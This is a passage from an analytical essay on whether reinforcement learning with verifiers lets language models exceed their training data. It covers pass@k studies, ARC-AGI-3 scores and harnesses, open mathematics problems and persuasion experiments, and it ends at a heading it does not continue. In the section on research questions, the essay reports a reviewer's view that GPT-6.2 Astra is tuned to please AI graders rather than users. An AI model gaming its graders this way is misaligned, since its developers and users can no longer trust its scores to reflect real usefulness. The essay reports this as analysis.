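Many mathematics and programming problems, unlike research proposals, have answers that a verifier can check, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on them without showing it any solutions. This makes reinforcement learning the most promising way for a model to go beyond what people have written. But a verifier can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the training adds abilities the base model lacked or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do.

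### How training with a verifier works

A common procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model samples several solutions to the same problem, say 16.
2. The verifier gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of 0.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's *advantage*.
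4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out what this means for a group of G solutions of which m are correct:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{G-m}}.$$

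If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.7 and each incorrect one −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

### What single-try accuracy can hide

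Suppose a base model has a probability p of 1% of solving a problem in one attempt. Its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is $1-(1-p)^k$, or about 92% for k = 256. If reinforcement learning raises p to 80%, single-attempt accuracy rises eightyfold, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. Anyone with a verifier and enough computing power could already have got the answer from the base model. A large rise in single-attempt accuracy may therefore involve no new ability.

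The opposite problem arises when p is very small. At p = 0.0001, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success about 0.16% of the time, so the model would need about 625 batches on the same problem, on average, to produce one. The procedure needs batches that contain both successes and failures, and Cai and colleagues show that these are most likely when the model solves the problem half the time.

Benchmark pass@k scores are averages over many problems, and this average can fall at large k while single-try accuracy rises. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts but never solves B. Its average single-try accuracy rises from 6% to 47.5%, but its average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

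### Base models given many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this pattern in real models. It compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models did better when given one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

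They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 problems from a collection of competition mathematics, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
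| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the problems used to train the model. But when Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six resulting models scored above the base model at 256 attempts, by up to 1.2 points.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that its starting model had not.

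Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once about 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 64% of the time in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the AIME problems that the base model rarely solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one properly reasoned solution for five out of six. The programming results also suggest that the success wasn't luck, because it is almost impossible to pass a full set of program tests by guessing.

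Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what it can solve. They suggest that the model rarely produces solutions unlike those the base model favors, and that when it does, they are usually nonsense, which the training then discourages. A model trained instead on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. This fits the view that data bounds ability, because the stronger model's solutions were new data.

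The training run in the table lasted only 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even under extensive sampling. With an ordinary language model, however, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour was absent before reinforcement learning, very rare, or copied from a document in the pretraining data.

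### Shortcuts absent from the pretraining data

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this difficulty by inventing a small language and generating all the pretraining data. The language has rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They trained a transformer from scratch on long chains of these replacements and their reverses, always one rule at a time.

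The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reduce a long string to a single letter. The verifier checked only the format and the final letter. The model had 256 tokens for each answer, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. Training covered three levels of difficulty, while the test went up to level five.

At levels four and five, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge steps. Given "bae", for instance, the rules turn "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a", but the trained model could replace "bae" with "a" directly. These merged steps were valid and had never appeared as single steps in the pretraining data. They became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single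 steps at about 12,500. Iterations in such different experiments aren't directly comparable, but this shows that a short run can end before a change appears.

For comparison, the researchers tried rejection fine-tuning, which keeps the model's successful answers and trains on them as ordinary text. The model improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning, then levelled off. A successful answer may contain an invalid step that did no harm, and rejection fine-tuning teaches the model to copy that step. Reinforcement learning also uses the failed answers, so it discourages steps that occur more often in failures than in successes.

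This is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only selects among solutions the base model can already produce in practice. However, the model gained a faster method, and the base model might have solved the same problems one step at a time if allowed longer answers. The researchers report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model reached shortened solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024.

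### Combining skills the model already has

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. The researchers wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, such as by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, then split the functions into two sets. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that combined two functions from one set, and tested it on combinations from the other.

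The model solved 64% of the unseen two-function problems and 27% of the three-function problems, although its training had never combined more than two functions. A model that had practised only single functions stayed below 25% on two functions and near zero on three. A model trained with rejection fine-tuning on the two-function problems solved 15% of problems with two functions and at most 2.6% with three.

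With many attempts, the results depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts rose, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies had used problems the base models could already solve within many attempts, which left little for reinforcement learning to add. This explanation fits MATH500, where the base model reached 96% at 256 attempts. It fits the competition problems in the table less well, because the base model failed 31% of the unseen ones and training did not reduce that share.

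The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on combinations of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basic skills of Countdown; without them, it failed completely.

However, the starting model may have been worse at combining functions than the original Llama. It had just been trained only on single functions, and more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination. Reinforcement learning may have partly restored a skill that this training had suppressed. But if that were the whole explanation, rejection fine-tuning on the same problems should have helped more than it did.

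Other studies suggest that training has to include combinations of skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after practising them, but almost always failed when a problem required two together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters that trained on pairs scored 69% to 80% on chains of three, compared with 40% to 70% for models trained only on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

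Even then, the skill can be uneven. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown. The models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with unfamiliar structures, but they remained weak at expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

### What pass@k measures when k is large

The trained model's growing lead on five-function problems looks like the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, but the same formula can produce both. Suppose training makes a correct answer a hundred times more likely in each of two cases:

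| Single-try success, before and after | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, then 100% | 99 points | 8 points |
| 0.01%, then 1% | 1 point | 90 points |

Whether the curves converge or separate depends largely on how often the base model succeeded. A change in the trained model's lead therefore doesn't prove that training created a new ability or that it added nothing.

No answer has a probability of exactly zero in a language model, so pass@k approaches 100% for every model as k grows. The same is true of a program that types tokens at random, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so pass@k doesn't measure ability when k is astronomically large. A claim that a base model "could already" solve a problem has to state the number of attempts, and that number should be small enough that someone could generate and check them all. A thousand attempts is practical for a school mathematics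 problem but not for a month-long software project.

Making a model more reliable at each step can also greatly improve its performance on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, independently. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1024 is about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model completes the task on the first try 82% of the time. For practical purposes, that is a new ability, even though training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

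### Supplying the first successes

Reinforcement learning still needs some successes to start from, which may explain one disagreement about combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small algebra problems, where each result is used in the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five produced large gains if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it produced none, although the models could solve the separate parts. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. But Yuan and colleagues trained on the shortest combinations, which their starting model could already solve fairly often when given many attempts. A model that begins with chains of three to five may succeed so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from.

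Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing successes with solutions written by a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they gave the student model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. The teacher then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the student trained on those solutions before reinforcement learning. The researchers applied this method to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, drawing the training problems from one collection and testing on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

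On average, the new training raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. Across the five models, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 problems that the base models had solved.

So the large-k curve did move, but reinforcement learning may not be the cause. The teacher's solutions were new data, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model raises the curve. Cai and colleagues did not test a model that had only the teacher's solutions, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning added. Their base scores are also odd. A DeepSeek model trained specifically to reason got only 15% on MATH500 in a single attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 50%. Perhaps the test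 cut off long answers, in which case some of the improvement would come from learning to answer within the limit.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) provided help in the prompt instead. At the start of training, half of the prompts contained two solved examples, and this share fell steadily to zero. One test used Q, a programming language for financial databases, and a 7-billion-parameter model previously trained on some Q code. Before training, the model scored 0% on the 136 test problems, and 0.4% with examples in the prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score to 5.0%, mainly by teaching it to write valid code, and the new method raised it to 26.3%. The examples came from a bank of only 50 programs. The paper did not report results for many attempts per problem, so the base model might have solved some of the same problems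 given enough tries.

These studies support the weak form of the claim about distance from the data. When a model almost never succeeds at a task, ordinary reinforcement learning adds little, but a few dozen well-chosen examples can be enough for the model to start improving.

### Self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the clearest cases of ability beyond human data, because they learned without any human games. Yuan and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which trained from scratch and beat human experts at Go, as the most famous example of reinforcement learning producing new strategies.

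Both programs used a network that took a position and output a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search explored promising continuations to find a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After the game, training adjusted the network to better predict the search's moves and who won. The improved network then made the search stronger in later games.

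Three things made this possible. The rules defined every legal move. A simulator computed the exact position after any sequence of moves, using almost no compute, so the programs could look ahead and play millions of games. Every finished game had a definite result, which served as the win signal.

Self-play also solves the problem of getting a first success. When a program plays Go against itself, one side wins even if both play terribly, so every game contains a success to encourage and a failure to discourage. The opponent improves along with the program, so the program's chance of winning stays near one half, which is the most useful mixture of successes and failures according to Cai and colleagues' formula. A fixed collection of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so the model may find most of them too easy or too hard.

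Yue and colleagues point to another difference. A Go program chooses among at most a few hundred moves, while a language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of over 100,000. Random sequences of tokens would almost never form a valid proof, so developers have to start from a pretrained model, and its pretraining then restricts which attempts it generates.

Most domains lack a perfect simulator and a reliable way to measure success, and many also lack complete rules. Formal mathematics comes closest to Go, because a proof checker applies exact rules and accepts only valid proofs, although somebody still has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. In programming, a computer can run any program exactly, but tests usually check only part of what the user wants. Medicine has none of the three, because nobody can write down all the rules of the human body or simulate it exactly,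 and a clinical trial may take years to produce an uncertain result. Developers can build artificial training environments for some tasks in these domains, but each environment takes work to build, and the quality of the results depends on how closely it resembles the real task.

AlphaZero shows that a learner with a good enough verifier can exceed human performance. It is much weaker evidence about how far a learner can go beyond its training data, because the program kept generating new data of exactly the kind it needed. Such a system is limited by what it can generate and have judged correctly, rather than by what people have already written.

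### When the critic can no longer judge

Millidge regards reinforcement learning in general as prediction on data that the model keeps renewing. He argues that it is limited by the critic, meaning whatever judges the results, and that progress stops when the critic can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one. He thinks such training could lead to superintelligence in domains where judgement is perfect. In other domains, one would have to hope that the ability carries over, as some skill in mathematics does to conversation, or that a system superhuman in checkable domains could help find a way to keep improving in the rest.

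The critic can be less capable than the model, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with factoring large numbers. But training depends on how well the critic recognises success, and the critic may become much less reliable as problems get harder.

Suppose a critic accepts every correct answer but also 2% of incorrect ones. If the model is right half the time, 98% of accepted answers are correct. If the model is right 1% of the time, the share falls to 34%. If it is right 0.01% of the time, the share is 0.5%, so almost all the answers that training reinforces are wrong. A critic that works well on problems the model can already solve may therefore be useless for teaching it harder ones. Sampling more answers doesn't help, because the number of accepted errors grows in proportion to the number of correct answers.

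## What the strongest systems do on unfamiliar problems

Developers of the most capable models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot show that a problem was far from anything a model had trained on in the way they can with three-digit sums or a cutoff date. Anyone who cites a frontier model's success as evidence has to argue case by case that the problem was new, and some of these arguments are much better than others.

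A question written after a model's training cutoff may still ask about things covered in its training data. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) gave clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that runs on a single graphics card. It answered 67% of all 529,939 clues from 41 years of the show, and 65% of the 8,950 that aired after its training cutoff. They take the small gap as evidence that the model reaches beyond its training distribution. The gap does show that the model wasn't just reciting memorised clues, but most clues written in 2025 probably ask about history, geography or science that people had been writing about for decades, so only the wording was new. Noever and McKee also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 300 clues from each group, and it got 96% and 95% right. That model dates from 2026, so it may have trained on the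 2025 clues.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, tries to build novelty into its tests. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn, the player presses a key or clicks on a cell and sees what changes. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

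The designers assumed only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, which limits how much practising on the public ones can help.

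According to ARC Prize, humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two finished it, so a typical person would do worse than the 100% figure suggests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, its score for that level is

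$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total. A model that finished just the first level of every such game, using 3.7 times the baseline number of actions, would score 0.5%.

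### How the scores rose

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, when ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that they often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the general rule. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from their training data. One would expect such failures from a system that falls back on its nearest familiar example, as Zhao and colleagues' small models did with pairs of operations.

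Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on the private games.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

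A harness is the software that shows the model the game and passes on the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two versions. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had already shown in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

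Both scores came from the same model with the same training, so missing training data cannot explain the 25-point difference. The better harness let the model use an ability it already had. Training may still have contributed to the difference, because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and a harness that deletes that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, but he rules out harnesses designed for the benchmark. Even when a harness is fair, its scores are not comparable with those from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness.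 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large rise.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it condensed each game into a kind of algebra, which may explain this efficiency. One short line might record the turn and the player's coordinates, inventory and direction.

The result is relevant to the dispute between Yudkowsky and Pope about how far sample efficiency can rise above the human level. Within a single game, Astra learned from less experience than the people did. But the comparison leaves out Astra's earlier training, which included far more text than anyone could read and possibly many games.

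### Whether the models had practised on similar games

In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

But the foundation's own paper describes another way to raise the scores. A developer could have a model repeatedly invent similar tasks, attempt them and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of such tasks, a private test problem might closely resemble something the model had practised. Games with a clear win condition suit this method, although a game takes more work to invent than a single puzzle.

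ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. Models receive the colours as numbers. While working on one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours the benchmark uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

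Even a much smaller model can score well with such practice. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation set. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one processor. The network had no general knowledge, so a high score on a test of unfamiliar problems does not require broad ability. On ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules, it solved only about 17%.

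Claude Opus 5 raised the same suspicion, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on data from games of this genre.

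Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had made broader but much smaller gains on Witness. His results are decent evidence that the jump on ARC-AGI-3 overstates the general improvement, but they don't show what Anthropic trained on, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

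What the scores imply about distance from the training data therefore depends on whether we consider individual games or kinds of game. If leaks were negligible, each private game was new to the models, so their success refutes the strong form of the claim for individual games. For kinds of game, we can't tell without knowing how many similar games the developers used. Chollet distinguishes problems that are new to the system from problems that are also new to its developer, and every developer has known what an ARC-AGI-3 game looks like since March.

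Marcus, a long-time critic of AI companies' claims, writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra looks impressive, and he mentions several reports that it is a genuine advance. He welcomes its explicit symbolic models of the games but considers it an open question how robust this ability is. He expects the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize likewise notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

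### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem gives a stronger guarantee of novelty. The training data can't contain a proof unless somebody published one and everyone else overlooked it. However, the training data may contain all the methods a proof needs.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has collected 68 open problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems solved two of them within the fixed budget. That is only 3%, but any genuine solution goes beyond what the people who wrote the training data had managed. Because the set and the budget are fixed, it also gives a success rate, which most announcements of mathematical breakthroughs do not. (A company that tried ten thousand problems and published its fifty successes would look the same as one that tried fifty and solved them all.)

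OpenAI has reported far more results. In its July article on ARC-AGI-3, it states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about whether every network that stays connected when any one line is removed has a set of loops that covers each line exactly twice. In October, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

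Even when a proof passes Lean's checks, a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what the author claims. For example, someone could easily prove a famous conjecture about all networks if they had accidentally defined "network" to include only trivial ones. Even a spectacular claim therefore tells us little until specialists have read it. In November, the newsletter writer thezvi mentioned a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but did not assess it.

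A checker also cannot determine whether a proof recombines known methods or introduces a new one. Specialists who know the literature have to judge that, and 722 manuscripts will take them a long time. If they conclude that every proof combines known techniques, that would fit the view that models get their methods from training data, as Ruis and colleagues found for much simpler mathematics. But it would not support the strong claim that a model cannot outperform its contributors, because the contributors had the same techniques and had not found the proofs. Much of human mathematics also consists of such combinations.

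The mathematical results also say little about problems that, unlike proofs, have no reliable checker.

### Research questions

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose tasks that are harder to score. They gave AI agents unpublished research questions in machine learning, so the agents could not have read the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected the results in both case studies. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

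This pattern fits the idea that training on checkable tasks made the models good at checkable work. It is easy to check whether code runs, but deciding whether an experiment answers the question takes judgement, as does ranking research proposals, which models could barely do. However, the study includes only two cases, and the original authors may have judged the work by how they would have done it themselves. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra. The study is better evidence that engineering skill doesn't guarantee research judgement than that models will continue to lack it.

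Complaints about a newer model fit the same pattern. Thezvi's November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If he is right, the model may have learned to get high scores in training, which only roughly reflect what users want. However, these are the impressions of one reviewer and the users he quotes, and they aren't backed by a controlled comparison.

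### Persuasion

The data claim also leads to testable predictions, including one about persuasion. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people but get almost no practice at changing a real person's mind and seeing whether it worked. Such practice would be expensive to provide, and AI systems might be poor substitutes for human listeners. Some people therefore expected models to remain weak at persuasion even after they became very capable in other areas.

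*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than asking people whether they found an argument convincing.

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage mainly to how much information the AI could supply, and how quickly. When they limited an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. So the models won by having more relevant facts and arguments ready, perhaps without any special insight into their listeners. Their pretraining data covers such facts and arguments very well.

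The prediction was wrong about how well models would persuade, but it is harder to judge as an argument about where skills come from. Supporters of the data claim can say that training data always covered persuading with information, but not reading a listener's mood or building trust over several months. People who expected models to have poor social skills had already allowed, before the results, that a model might persuade through superior knowledge instead, so this defence is not just an excuse made up afterward. The experiments therefore leave the narrower prediction about social skills largely untested.

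It also matters whether developers had trained the models to persuade. If a developer had rewarded a model for changing listeners' minds, its success would show only that such training works. Even ordinary chatbot training may provide some practice, because preference tuning rewards answers that people like. Users also sometimes say in chat logs that the model changed their mind, and a developer could use those statements as training labels. A cleaner test would start from a base model, give it only enough training to hold a conversation, and leave out any reward based on people's approval. Comparing that model with a normally trained one would show how much of the skill comes from practice.

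### Whether abilities rise together

If each ability depended only on its own data, one might expect progress in different areas to be unrelated. In fact, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI has analysed this pattern statistically and found a common factor across benchmarks. In such an analysis, one writes the score of model i on benchmark j as

$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j g_i + u_{ij}.$$

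Here $\mu_j$ is the average score on the benchmark, $g_i$ is a single number for the model, and $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly that number affects this benchmark. The remainder, $u_{ij}$, is the part of the score that the common factor doesn't explain. If the remainders are small, one number per model is enough to predict most of its scores.

The correlation is consistent with $g_i$ measuring either general intelligence or a developer's budget. Suppose one company buys 1,000 training environments in each of ten fields, another buys 100 in each, and nothing a model learns in one field helps in any other. The first company's model will still be better in all ten fields, and the analysis will find a strong common factor. Large developers do collect data for many fields at once, and each new generation of models usually also gets more computation.

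METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR compared domains in 2025, horizons were growing in most of them but varied enormously. They were far shorter for operating a computer by sight than for programming or mathematics. The growth across domains might come from a general ability or from developers working on all of them. The differences are too large for a single time horizon to summarise a model's abilities well, but how well the training data covers each domain is only one possible reason for them.

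ARC Prize's three benchmarks allow a similar comparison within a single series. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, every model with more than 90% on ARC-AGI-3 also has more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Lower down, the relationship is much looser:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
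| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the grid puzzles, but Sonnet 5.5 scores 70 points higher on the games. Sonnet 5.5 may be better at learning by trial and error, or its developers may have given it more practice at games. The gap could also come from a difference in harness, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness. Whatever the reason, being able to infer a rule from examples was not enough to do well on the games.

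Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale could rank such systems in a principled way. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. Reducing that to one number requires deciding how to divide the possible tasks and how much weight to give each, and different reasonable choices produce different rankings. They think this applies to people too. We learn language easily but are slow at arithmetic, and we treat our mix of strengths as the standard only because we are used to it.

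They expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes within the same field. Neither a silly mistake nor an excellent score on one kind of test therefore proves whether a system has great general ability. This matters for the dispute about data, where both sides often argue from a single striking failure or success. It is also another reason not to treat uneven capabilities as proof that data sets the limits.

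But Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is mainly about measurement. There may be no principled way to combine skill at chemistry and skill at persuasion into one score, but training on chemistry might still improve persuasion. To test this, a developer could train two otherwise identical models on new data from nine fields and give one of them data from a tenth as well. If ability in the tenth field rose almost as much in the model without that data, its improvement would have to come from something the fields share. Yin and colleagues' experiments with mathematics and chat did this on a small scale and found a good deal of transfer, though it was uneven. Only the developers of frontier models have the data and computing power to run the experiment on those models.

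## What data limits imply for forecasts of superintelligence

How far skills carry over from one field to another matters most for forecasts in which AI research is automated first. Programs either run or fail, and many machine-learning experiments produce a score, so developers may be able to automate AI research well before medicine or management. Some forecasters expect everything else to follow quickly. AI 2027, for example, predicts that within a year of fully automating coding, AI systems would be far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It could take much longer if each skill depends on data from its own field.

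### Reed's argument

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, set out the case for a much longer wait in May. His argument goes as follows:

1. An AI system gets good at most skills only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most skills.
3. Better sample efficiency cannot make up for this, because for most skills the data doesn't exist at all.
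4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot supply it either. Automated researchers cannot judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some of the data can come only from markets, whose participants have preferences that nobody knows in advance.
5. The data will therefore become available only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy.

Reed concludes that automating AI research will not rapidly produce superintelligence in most other fields. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. He expects a system improving itself inside a data centre to score higher and higher on its developers' tests without improving as much at the real tasks. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, and he allows that an AI company could collect the data by running factories and other businesses itself, though that would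 also be slow and expensive.

### Forethought's reply

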